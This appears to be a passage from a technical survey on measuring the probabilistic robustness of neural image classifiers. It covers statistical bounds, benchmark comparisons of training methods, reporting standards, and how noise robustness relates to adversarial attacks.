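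The minimum robustness is the hardest of these figures to compare, because it depends on how many inputs the assessor tested. For the second classifier above, a test of ten images has a 90% chance of including none of the failing kind, which would give a minimum robustness of 100%. A test of 1,000 images would almost certainly include one and give 0%.

The number of images also limits the precision of an average. Testing 100 perturbations on each of 100 images gives 10,000 results, but results from the same image are not independent. With the second classifier, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 images is of the failing kind, and in that case more perturbations of the same images would not reveal the failures. An assessor who needs only the average should instead test more randomly chosen images, with one random perturbation for each. The results are then independent, so the Clopper-Pearson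 interval applies directly.

### Distributions of the largest tolerated perturbation

Certified accuracy depends on a radius chosen in advance. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, point out that two networks can have similar scores at that radius even if images barely pass on one and pass by a wide margin on the other. They therefore look for each image's critical radius, the largest at which a verifier can prove that the label stays correct, and study how these radii are distributed.

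Their procedure finds the critical radius by running the verifier at several radii in parallel. A proof at one radius makes the queries at smaller radii unnecessary, and a counterexample makes those at larger radii unnecessary. The procedure then starts new queries between the largest proved radius and the smallest refuted one. Some queries run out of time or memory, so in practice the result is a lower bound on the true critical radius.

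For 11 of 12 widely used classifiers of handwritten digits, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test supported a log-normal distribution of radii, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a normal distribution. The test is not very sensitive to the ends of a distribution, so it gives weaker evidence about the least robust images. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images. Images that were robust in one network tended to be robust in the others, but some images that one network misclassified after a small change needed a much larger change before another network misclassified them.

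Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, usually increased the critical radii significantly, but most of the resulting distributions were not log-normal. Verification also required too much computation to give precise distributions for some networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on traffic signs.

Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, reduce the distribution to a single number. For a permitted error σ, the robustness margin is the radius ε that satisfies

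P(critical radius < ε) = σ.

With σ = 0.05, 95% of correctly classified images are robust at that radius. Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that practitioners can choose an acceptable share of exceptions more easily than a radius in pixel values. The radius still matters when someone uses the result, because a margin of 0.01 is enough only if the expected perturbations are smaller than that.

The confidence bounds come from sorting the measured radii. If an assessor measures n images, the number whose critical radius lies below the true margin follows a binomial distribution with probability σ. For n = 200 and σ = 0.05, this number has about a 97% probability of being between 4 and 16. The true margin therefore lies between the 4th and 17th smallest radii with about 97% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution. If only a lower limit is needed, the earlier rule for clean samples applies,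 and the smallest of 59 radii gives that limit with 95% confidence.

Another estimator fits a log-normal distribution to all the radii. In the tests by Kielhöfer and colleagues, it needed about 100 images to show reliably which of two networks had the larger margin, while the sorting method, which does not assume a distribution, needed at least 200. With fewer than 20 images, the sorting method tended to favour one of two equally robust networks. A sample of 20 contains on average only one image from the worst 5%, and 36% of such samples contain none.

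The saving depends on the log-normal assumption, which failed for most of the adversarially trained networks that Bosman and colleagues examined. People often want to measure the robustness of such networks, and for them the sorting method is safer even though it requires twice as many images.

Sorting works as well for violation probabilities as it does for critical radii. An assessor who computes violation probabilities for 59 random images can be 95% confident that at most 5% of images have a higher violation probability than the worst of the 59.

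### Guarantees for inputs that nobody tested

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) uses a network's prediction confidence to give a guarantee for new inputs. Prediction confidence is the probability the network assigns to its chosen label, and is unrelated to the confidence level of a statistical test. The assessor draws random inputs and records the prediction confidence and the distance to the nearest counterexample for each. Suppose no sampled input with a prediction confidence of at least 0.9 has a counterexample within a distance of 0.02. If the sample is large enough, few new inputs with that prediction confidence will have a counterexample that close.

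The assessor can choose the values 0.9 and 0.02 after seeing the data, because the guarantee covers every such pair at once. It relies on an ε-net, a sample that contains at least one member of every set of a given kind whose probability is ε or more. Here each set consists of the inputs with a prediction confidence of at least κ and a distance below ρ, which form a corner region in a plot of distance against confidence. If a corner region contains no sampled input, its probability is below ε. The plot always has two dimensions, so the required sample size does not depend on the number of pixels or labels, or on the network.

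A low probability for the corner region means little if hardly any inputs have such a high prediction confidence. Blohm and colleagues therefore divide by p_min, a lower bound on the share of inputs that do:

P(distance < ρ, given prediction confidence ≥ κ) < ε / p_min.

With ε = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, the limit is 1%, and 99% confidence requires 989,534 inputs. With ε = 0.0025 and p_min = 0.05, the limit is 5% and the number falls to 31,635.

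An assessor who fixes a few levels of prediction confidence in advance needs far fewer inputs. By the clean-sample rule, the smallest distance among 459 inputs that reach a single level gives the 1% limit at 99% confidence. With 20 levels, the allowed error is divided among them, which raises the requirement to about 760 inputs per level. Even if only 1% of inputs reach the highest level, that takes about 76,000 inputs in total, one thirteenth of the number above.

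The distances can come from any local method, which Blohm and colleagues call an oracle. A verifier gives a distance within which no counterexample exists. An attack gives the distance to a counterexample it found, but a closer one may exist, so the guarantee then covers the attack's results on new inputs, not the network's true robustness there. The proof also works for other measures, so a violation probability could replace the distance.

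The guarantee assumes that the sampled inputs come from the same distribution as the new ones. Otherwise the limit grows to (ε + Λ) / (p_min - Λ), where Λ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event. In the 1% case, the limit rises to 12% at Λ = 0.001 and exceeds 100% at Λ = 0.005, where it no longer guarantees anything. Blohm and colleagues imitated new data by adding Gaussian noise to validation images, which makes Λ hard to know.

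Blohm and colleagues therefore checked the results on separate test images, in 230 runs on 40 networks that classify digits or CIFAR-10 images. The test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 runs. The other 19 runs failed this check, a rate of 8.3%, although the chosen confidence level allows only 1%. The deviations were small, with a highest estimated violation rate of 1.7% against a limit of 1%. They link many of the failures to particular splits of the data, which fits the concern about Λ. The largest network had about 9.5 million parameters and took about five hours per run after adversarial training.

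### PRBench: 229 networks under random noise

*PRBench* compares training methods by probabilistic robustness, using 229 networks of ten architectures trained on seven image datasets. The architectures range from a four-layer convolutional network to a vision transformer with 307 million parameters. For every test image that a network labels correctly, the benchmark draws 100 random perturbations and measures how often the label stays correct.

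PGD training, the standard form of adversarial training, takes ten gradient steps to find a harmful perturbation of each training image, then trains the network on the perturbed image. TRADES trains the network on the original image and adds a penalty when the network's output changes under attack. *PRBench* adds a variant, KL-PGD, which searches for the perturbation that changes the output most, as TRADES does, but then trains the network on the perturbed image, as PGD training does.

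Other methods target probabilistic robustness directly. The simplest, corruption training, adds one random perturbation to each training image. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey and colleagues, 2022) minimises CVaR, the tail average introduced earlier, for a chosen share of the perturbations. It draws 20 perturbations per image and raises a threshold if more than the chosen share of losses exceed it, or lowers the threshold if fewer do. Only losses above the threshold then change the network, so with a share of 10%, roughly the worst two of the 20 perturbations affect training. A related method replaces CVaR with a measure that uses all the losses but gives more weight to high ones.

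The hybrid method AT-PR runs several PGD attacks on each image. It moves from each counterexample towards correctly labelled inputs until the label becomes correct, and measures the distance. It then trains on the counterexample with the greatest distance, which should lie in the widest pocket of violations.

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 0.03 is about 8/255, the radius used in training. "Steady images" are those the network classified correctly under at least 99% of the random perturbations at radius 0.03.

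| Training method | Correct without noise | Robustness at 0.03 | Robustness at 0.12 | Steady images | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 89.82% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 94.90% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 92.56% | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 98.24% | 160 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 98.01% | 30 |
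| TRADES | 83.34% | 99.55% | 94.55% | 98.22% | 25 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 99.63% | 94.72% | 98.14% | 27 |

Adversarial training greatly increased robustness to noise, even though it never used random noise and the noise at 0.12 is almost four times as large as the training perturbations. CVaR took 20 times as long as uniform noise training and did worse in every column. The share of steady images is approximate because 100 samples are too few to test a 1% tolerance precisely. An image that fails on 2% of perturbations still has a 40% chance of counting as steady.

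The type of noise also matters. The next table gives robustness at radius 0.12 for the same architecture.

| Training method | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.07% | 30.60% | 29.79% |
| Uniform noise | 70.48% | 49.32% | 48.09% |
| Gaussian noise | 85.32% | 70.46% | 69.42% |
| Laplace noise | 84.40% | 66.42% | 65.16% |
| PGD | 94.85% | 91.54% | 91.29% |

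PGD ranked first for every type of noise, and its results worsened the least when the type changed. Training with Gaussian noise gave better results on uniform noise than training with uniform noise did, so matching the training noise to the test noise was not the best policy here. But noise types with the same radius can differ in strength. Uniform noise up to a radius r has a standard deviation of 0.58r, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of r has one of 0.72r after clipping to the same range.

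*PRBench* hypothesises from these results that separate training methods for probabilistic robustness may have little practical use, because adversarial training already provides it. The paper calls this hypothesis bold, says it rests on the current evaluation setting, and offers it to prompt further tests. It also says that the separate methods are not obsolete, and notes that the methods based on random noise keep more accuracy on unaltered images.

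### Counting the images that a network gets wrong

The robustness figures exclude every image that the network mislabels without noise. PGD's 99.63% therefore covers only 83.83% of the test images, while the standard network's 97.64% covers 94.85%. *PRBench* excludes mislabelled images because keeping a wrong label under noise is not a useful kind of robustness. It quotes a paper in support, but that paper gives these images a robustness of zero instead of excluding them, which lowers the score of a less accurate network.

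Multiplying robustness by accuracy gives the share of all pairs of test image and perturbation for which the model's label is correct both with and without the noise. The products below use uniform test noise.

| Training method | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
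| CVaR | 88.7% | 78.9% | 61.4% |
| AT-PR | 86.1% | 84.7% | 82.4% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.2% | 85.7% | 82.9% |

At 0.03, the radius used in training, the standard network is now nine points ahead of the PGD-trained one. Even for steady images, it leads 85.2% to 82.2%. At 0.08, training with Gaussian noise is about four points ahead of the best adversarial method in the table. At 0.12, PGD training is far better than standard training, but only level with Gaussian noise training.

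These products are lower bounds on accuracy under noise, because noise may turn a wrong label into the right one. Such corrections are unlikely to reverse the order again at 0.03. PGD mislabels enough of the unaltered images (16%) for a reversal to be possible, but a network that keeps 99.6% of its correct labels under noise probably keeps most of its wrong ones too.

With larger networks, standard training can stay ahead of PGD training even under strong noise. With standard training, the largest vision transformer reached 98.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and kept 88.07% of its correct labels at radius 0.12, for a product of 86.7%. With PGD training, its accuracy was 87.85% and it kept 97.46% of its correct labels, for a product of 85.6%. Training with uniform noise gave the highest product, 89.1%. But on the smallest transformer, KL-PGD was ahead of uniform noise training at that radius, with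 83.8% against 74.6%.

The comparison at 0.12 also favours adversarial training because the noise-trained networks were trained only on perturbations of up to 8/255. An engineer who expects noise at 0.12 would normally train with noise of that size, and these results don't show how well that would work.

*PRBench* also compares robustness on training and test images, and the gap is larger for PGD (11.4 percentage points at 0.03) than for uniform noise training (4.8). These gaps can't refer to the robustness figures above, because adding 11.4 points to 99.63% would give 111% on the training images. They make sense if images the model misclassifies count as failures, since adding 11.4 points to PGD's product of 83.5% gives 94.9%. The benchmark therefore seems to count these images as failures in the gaps but not in the robustness figures.

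Its overall ranking, which puts adversarial training first, also depends on which measures it includes and how it combines them. It rescales seven measures, including accuracy, robustness and training time, so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds them with equal weights. Standard training scores near zero on one of the seven, robustness to attack, which someone who expects only random noise has no reason to include.

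The hypothesis is therefore too broad for a designer who wants the most correct labels under random noise. Adversarial training makes correct labels very stable, but noise training often gives more correct labels overall, and training with uniform noise took a tenth of the time that PGD training did. Neither way of counting supports using CVaR, at least on ResNet-18.

### Weighting by use

A test set rarely contains each kind of input as often as it occurs in use. Reliability engineers describe the actual mix with an operational profile, which gives the share of uses that each kind of input accounts for. The probability of a wrong label in use is then

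P(failure) = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + ... + wm·fm,

where w is the share of uses for each of m kinds of input, and f is the probability of a wrong label for that kind, with its usual noise. Errors on unperturbed inputs have to count in f, because a user is affected by a wrong label whether or not noise caused it.

Suppose a roadside camera's classifier fails on 0.1% of images in daylight, 1% at dusk and 20% in fog. A test set with equal numbers of each gives an average failure rate of 7.0%. If 90% of the images in use are taken in daylight, 9% at dusk and 1% in fog, the rate is 0.38%. In a month when the shares are 86%, 9% and 5%, the rate roughly triples to 1.18%, although the network hasn't changed.

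*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea by dividing the input space into small cells, estimating the probability of a wrong label in each, and weighting it by how likely an input is to fall there. The method uses robustness figures as evidence about reliability, but both the weights and the failure rates are uncertain. Cells without any test results add their full weight to a guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate, like the undecided boxes earlier.

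Estimating the weights is difficult for images, which have thousands of dimensions. Li and colleagues instead generate inputs with a probabilistic program, which builds each example through a series of random choices. Experts can encode their knowledge in the program's structure, and it can produce as many examples as a test needs. The result applies to the program's images, so someone still has to compare them with real ones. When recordings from actual use are available, testers can sample inputs from them at random instead of estimating the weights.

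When a network's use changes, its failure rate can change by at most Λ, the total variation distance between the old and the new mix of inputs. Moving four percentage points of the mix from daylight to fog gives Λ = 0.04, so the failure rate can change by at most 4 percentage points. The actual change is 0.8 points. We can calculate this limit without knowing any failure rates, but it assumes that the failure rate on each kind of input stays the same.

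### Standards

ISO/IEC 24029, the international standard for assessing the robustness of neural networks, treats formal and statistical assessment as different kinds of evidence. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview and classifies methods as statistical, formal or empirical. Part 2, from 2023, covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties. A claim of conformity should therefore name the part and edition.

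### What a reported figure must state

A figure such as "99.6% robust" can't be checked without the following details.

| What to state | Why the figure depends on it |
|---|---|
| The exact network, its number format and any preprocessing | Rounding weights or inputs can create or remove violations |
| The property, and whether it refers to the true label or the network's own | A network that always gives the same wrong label scores 0% or 100% |
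| The perturbation region: norm, radius, pixel scale and treatment of values out of range | Clipping more than doubled the violation probability in one earlier example |
| The input distribution, including its spread and any dependence between pixels | At radius 0.12, the standard ResNet-18 keeps 47% of its correct labels under uniform noise and 31% under Gaussian noise |
| The number of test inputs, how the assessor chose them and what use they represent | The same camera classifier fails on 7.0% or 0.38% of images |
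| Accuracy without perturbation, and how misclassified inputs count | This can reverse the order of standard and adversarial training |
| The summary used: average, share within a tolerance, quantile or minimum | Two networks with the same average can differ on every other summary |
| The kind of result: exact count, sound bound, confidence interval with its level, or estimate without a guarantee | A sound bound and an unverified estimate can be the same number |
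| For sampling: perturbations per input, violations found, stopping rule and number of tests run | Repeating a failed test raises the chance of passing by luck |
| For verifiers and counters: time limit, unfinished cases and how they count | Leaving out timeouts can remove the hardest inputs from the average |

A report should also give the raw counts, and where possible the code and random seeds. With the results for each input, a reader can compute a different summary or apply different weights without running the network again.

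A complete statement can still be short, as in this example: "We drew 2,000 images at random from one month of recordings, and the 8-bit network installed in the camera labelled 1,900 of them correctly. We added independent uniform noise of up to 8/255 to every colour value, redrawing any value outside the allowed range, and tested one perturbation per image. The network mislabelled 140 of the 2,000 perturbed images, or 7.0%, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 5.9% to 8.2%. We fixed the sample size in advance and ran no other tests."

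## What the figure is worth when an attacker chooses the input

The 7.0% in that example describes noise that nobody controls. An attacker searches for a perturbation that makes the classifier fail instead of drawing one at random. In the two-input example, 96.875% of inputs satisfy the property, yet an attacker who can submit any input in the square can choose (1, 1) and succeed every time. The same would be true if the violating triangle covered only a billionth of the square, as long as the attacker could find it.

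Finding violations is often easy. In *PRBench*, the standard ResNet-18 keeps 97.64% of its correct labels under random noise but has 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. A weak attack can also mislead an assessor: the network trained with CVaR labels 33.45% of test images correctly after 20 steps of PGD, but none after a Carlini-Wagner attack. Adversarial training does much better, but even the PGD-trained network keeps only about 55% of its correct labels under AutoAttack, compared with 99.63% under noise.

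Webb and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their measure, writing that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are when an effective adversary exists. Their method can miss counterexamples whose total probability is below its stopping threshold, and an attacker can use a counterexample with zero probability, such as a single point.

Anderson and Sojoudi call random noise and attack "disjoint" settings that need different methods. They argue that a worst-case analysis is too conservative for random noise, while a high-probability certificate may fail completely against an adversary. Their definitions still connect the two settings, because the probabilistic robustness level is the safety margin that a share 1 - ε of inputs reaches, and at ε = 0 it becomes the worst-case margin. But sampling can't establish the worst-case margin, because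 the number of samples required grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

### Where nobody is searching

In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) argues that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary for the many systems that face only chance disturbances, especially when the model is large and the environment benign. To be reliable, such a system must keep its risk below an acceptable threshold, which need not be zero. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects in front of an autonomous vehicle. Nobody is likely to train a perfectly robust one, or to prove that it is robust if they did, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe to sell. Anderson and Sojoudi add that an ISO guide on safety rejects the idea of absolute safety and sets tolerable risk as the goal.

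A tolerable risk applies to the whole system, so the assessor must work out what it implies for the network. Zhao distinguishes systems that run continuously from those that respond to occasional demands. The usual measure is failures per unit of time for the first kind and the probability of failure per demand for the second. Suppose an emergency shutdown may fail on at most one demand in 1,000. A classifier detects the emergency, and an independent pressure switch that misses one emergency in 100 backs it up. The classifier may then miss up to one emergency in ten.

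The calculation depends on the two failures being independent. If an attacker can make the classifier fail at will, only the switch still works as a safeguard, so the system fails on one demand in 100, ten times the limit. Heavy smoke that affects both sensors could raise the failure rate similarly without an attacker.

Zhao links worst-case robustness to the security of a system and probabilistic robustness to its safety and reliability. This distinction is sensible, but the link to safety and reliability needs a lot of evidence. The input distribution has to match actual use, a violation has to correspond to a failure of the system, and the uncertainty of each estimate has to carry through to the final claim. Zhao lists a complete case study of this kind as future work.

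### Repeated random tries

Some attackers don't optimise. Wang and colleagues describe unsophisticated ones who try random noise until something works, and they count resistance to such attackers as a security use of probabilistic robustness. If each independent try violates the property with probability p, then

P(at least one violation in n tries) = 1 - (1 - p)ⁿ.

| Violation probability | 100 tries | 10,000 tries | 1 million tries |
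|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |
| One in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

If the violation probability is 0.0001, an attacker with 10,000 tries has a 63% chance of success. Those tries take 30 seconds at the 0.003 seconds per run that PROVERO took on ImageNet networks. The violation probability therefore means little for security unless something limits the number of tries. A system can limit them by locking out a user after ten failures, but this doesn't stop an attacker who has a copy of the network.

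The assessor also has to do far more work than the attacker. To keep the attacker's chance of success in n tries below 1%, the violation probability must be at most about 0.01/n. By the rule for clean samples, showing this with 99% confidence takes about 460 samples per attacker try. For 10,000 tries, that is 4.6 million samples with no violations. Multi-level splitting can estimate such small probabilities with fewer runs, but its estimate is not an upper limit.

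The formula applies to one image with a known p. An average over many images can hide large differences between them. Suppose the average violation probability is 0.0001 because one image in 10,000 fails under every perturbation and the rest never fail. Trying 10,000 perturbations of one randomly chosen image succeeds 0.01% of the time, while trying one perturbation on each of 10,000 random images succeeds 63% of the time. An attacker who can choose the image only has to find one that fails.

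The tries also stop being independent if the attacker learns from them. If the system returns its scores, the attacker can see whether each change brought the input closer to a violation and build on the changes that did. The attacker learns something even if the system returns only the label.

### How far away a rare violation is

In images, the nearest violation can be very close to the input even when violations are rare under random noise. In two or three dimensions, rarity does roughly imply distance. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work out how the distance to the nearest violation relates to the violation rate for Gaussian noise and a flat decision boundary.

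Let every input value receive independent noise with standard deviation σ, and let the boundary lie at a straight-line distance d from the original input. Only the part of the noise that points directly at the boundary matters. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many input values there are, and a violation occurs when it exceeds d. The violation probability is therefore p = Φ(-d/σ), which gives

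d = -σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The radius in randomised smoothing comes from this relation. The relation doesn't include the number of input values, n, but the noise typically has length σ√n. The table compares that length with the distance to the nearest violation.

| Violation probability | Distance to nearest violation | Typical noise is longer by, for 3,072 values | Typical noise is longer by, for 150,528 values |
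|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33σ | 24 times | 167 times |
| 0.01% | 3.72σ | 15 times | 104 times |
| One in a million | 4.75σ | 12 times | 82 times |
| One in a billion | 6.00σ | 9 times | 65 times |

Ford and colleagues give an example with σ = 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. If 1% of noisy copies fail, the nearest violation is at distance 0.23. Typical noise has a length of 0.17 in three dimensions, which is less than that distance, but 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, a distance of 0.23 changes each value by about one brightness step, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 25 steps.

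Making violations rarer does little to move them farther from the input. If the boundary is flat, reducing the violation probability from 1% to one in a million only doubles the boundary's distance from the input. Moving it out to the typical length of the noise on a CIFAR-10 image would take a violation probability of about 10 to the power -669, which no feasible amount of sampling could establish. An excellent result under noise is therefore only slightly better than a good one against an attacker who can use the most harmful direction.

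### What holds without a flat boundary

Real decision boundaries aren't flat. Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for a set of violations of any shape. If the violation probability p is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest violation is at most -σ · Φ⁻¹(p), and it equals this limit when the boundary is flat. With σ = 0.1 and p = 1%, at least half of noisy copies lie within 0.23 of a violation. At least 90% lie within 0.36, by the general form of the inequality.

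The limit applies to distances from the noisy copies, so the nearest violation can be much farther from the original input, or much closer to it, than the flat-boundary formula predicts. Suppose the violations are all the points at least 5.71 from the original CIFAR-10 image. With σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies violate the property, but the nearest violation is 25 times as far from the original as the formula predicts. The typical noisy copy, at distance 5.54, is only about 0.17 from a violation, as the inequality requires. The nearest violation can be much closer than predicted if a tiny pocket of violations lies beside the original, because the pocket hardly changes the violation probability.

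The inequality is useful for a system whose inputs are already noisy. Suppose an attacker can add a small change to a camera image that has noise with σ = 0.1, and at least half of such images should withstand any change of length 0.5. Then the probability of a violation under noise alone must be below about one in 3.5 million. If the measured rate is higher, the system fails this requirement, and no attack is needed to show it. A lower rate doesn't prove that the system meets the requirement, because violations can be closer to the noisy images when the boundary isn't flat.

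Ford and colleagues tested how well the flat-boundary formula describes real networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies fail, then used PGD to look for the nearest violation. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most results were close to the formula's predictions. The adversarially trained network differed the most, with violations farther away than predicted. PGD may miss the closest violation, so the true distances could be shorter.

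For a single image, the actual distance to a mistake can differ a lot from the predicted distance. In one example, an ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a distance of about 0.25 for that mistake, and an attack aimed at the poodle label succeeded at 0.19. An attack that accepted any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. An assessor who measures how often one mistake occurs therefore learns little about the distance to other mistakes.

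A network that resists attack inside one region can still fail under chance disturbances that leave it. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, an adversarially trained network resisted small L∞ changes, but under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it labelled only 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned to threshold the pixels, which breaks the flat-boundary assumption. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%.

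Noise tests can still expose a false claim of security. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for ImageNet, such as compressing the image or removing noise from it before classification. Other researchers had already shown that these defences made gradients useless to the attacker but left the violations in place. None of the defences improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Measuring the violation probability before and after adding a defence takes little compute, and if the probability does not fall, that is a reason to distrust the defence.

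### Between the average and the worst case

Several measures lie between the average loss over random perturbations and the loss on the worst one. Rice and colleagues (2021) built a continuous range of them with the q-th powers described earlier. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes the 2022 paper on probabilistically robust learning, replaces robustness to all perturbations with robustness to most. The corresponding measure ignores a chosen share of perturbations, starting with the worst, and takes the highest loss among the rest, which is a quantile of the loss.

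The aim is to lose less accuracy on unaltered images than adversarial training does. But an attacker would look for exactly the perturbations that the measure leaves out.

Conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst cases, has a clearer meaning for security. The average over the worst 1/k of cases is the highest average loss that an attacker can cause by making each input at most k times as likely as it is under the input distribution. Submitting the worst of n random perturbations makes no input more than n times as likely, so an attacker who does this is within the limit for k = n. In the two-input example, the worst 5% of outputs average 1.58, so an attacker with 20 random tries can average at most 1.58, and actually averages 1.46.

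For a yes-or-no property, an attacker who can make any input at most k times likelier succeeds with probability at most k times the violation probability. If the violation probability is 0.0001 and k is 1,000, the attacker succeeds at most 10% of the time. An attacker who follows gradients can put all the probability on a single input, which no finite k allows. A measure defined to fall between the average and the worst case can therefore offer no protection against a gradient attack, which fits the result for the CVaR-trained network.

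### The limit set by overlapping classes

Some images are ambiguous, so no classifier can label all of them correctly. The lowest error rate any classifier could achieve is called the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, study how much it limits robustness. They count an input as a success if the classifier labels it correctly and at most a fraction κ of its perturbations change that label.

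A simple example is a classifier that takes one number as input and switches labels at zero. Every input within ε of zero has a counterexample within ε, so it is not strictly robust. Under uniform noise of up to ε, an input at distance d from zero changes its label with probability (ε - d)/(2ε). If the allowed probability of a change is κ, the input passes when d is at least ε(1 - 2κ). With κ = 10%, the strip of failing inputs on each side of zero shrinks from ε to 0.8ε.

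The gain is much larger in high dimensions. For an L∞ region around an n-dimensional input, Zhang and Sun replace ε with the smaller radius

ε · (1 - (2κ)^(1/n)).

They conclude that a classifier with the best possible score on this measure is fully robust inside this smaller radius at every input within the tolerance. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 2/255 and κ = 10%, the radius is about a thousandth of a brightness step, so an image stored in whole steps has no altered version that close. The result also applies to an ideal classifier, so it can't be used to certify a trained one.

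Requiring robustness with a tolerance seems to lower the achievable accuracy only slightly. On the two image datasets tested, the estimated ceiling with κ = 10% was close to the ceiling for ordinary accuracy and more than 27% above the one for strict robustness. On CIFAR-10, the best network reached 90.6%, within 0.2% of the estimated ceiling.

That estimate is too low to be a real ceiling. In *PRBench*, the ResNet-18 trained with uniform noise labels 94.17% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 97.78% of those meet the same 10% tolerance. So 92.1% of all the test images are labelled correctly and meet the tolerance, at almost four times the radius. The theory may still be sound, because the estimate also depends on how likely each label is for each image, which is hard to measure. But a small gap doesn't show that no improvement is possible.

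Zhang and Sun also tested a classifier that takes a majority vote over 100 random neighbours of each input. Voting improved the score in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 5.3 percentage points. They claim that voting always helps, but their proof appears to assume that one input's label changes while its neighbours' labels stay the same, whereas voting can change them all at once.

A tolerance of 10% is far too high for security. If an image only just meets it, 10% of the image's perturbations violate the property, so an attacker who draws 44 at random has a 99% chance of finding a violation.

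### Which figure to ask for

A violation probability is the right figure when disturbances arise by chance and the system can tolerate some failures, as with a camera that inspects parts inside a locked factory. The assessor derives the acceptable failure rate from the whole system, measures the noise, and tests the network against that rate. A certificate is useful if it's easy to obtain, because it covers every noise distribution within its region, but requiring one could lead the factory to choose a less accurate network.

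When an attacker can alter the input and has a copy of the network, or can train a similar one, the system needs a certificate that covers every change the attacker could make. Spam filters and malware detectors face this kind of attacker. Where no certificate is available, the assessor should treat the input as vulnerable, however low its violation probability. The share of images that survive the strongest known attacks is also worth reporting, but only as an upper limit on the share that are robust.

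A violation probability can support a security claim only if the attacker is restricted to random changes and something enforces a limit on the number of tries. The claim should then state the attacker's probability of succeeding at least once in the permitted tries, for the weakest input the attacker can choose.

Many systems need both figures. A network that reads road signs has to cope with sensor noise all the time, and anyone can put a sticker on a sign. Let a be the share of uses in which someone attacks, c the share of attacked inputs whose certificate covers everything the attacker can do, and p the failure rate from chance disturbances. If every attack without a certificate succeeds, then

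P(failure) = a · (1 - c) + (1 - a) · p.

If p is one in a million and one use in 10,000 is an attack, attacks cause 99% of the failures when there are no certificates, so making p smaller would hardly help. Certificates for two thirds of the attacked inputs would reduce the total failure rate by about two thirds. If attackers can tell which inputs lack a certificate, they'll choose those, and c falls to zero. The share a is also hard to estimate from past records, because people attack more often once they learn that attacks work.
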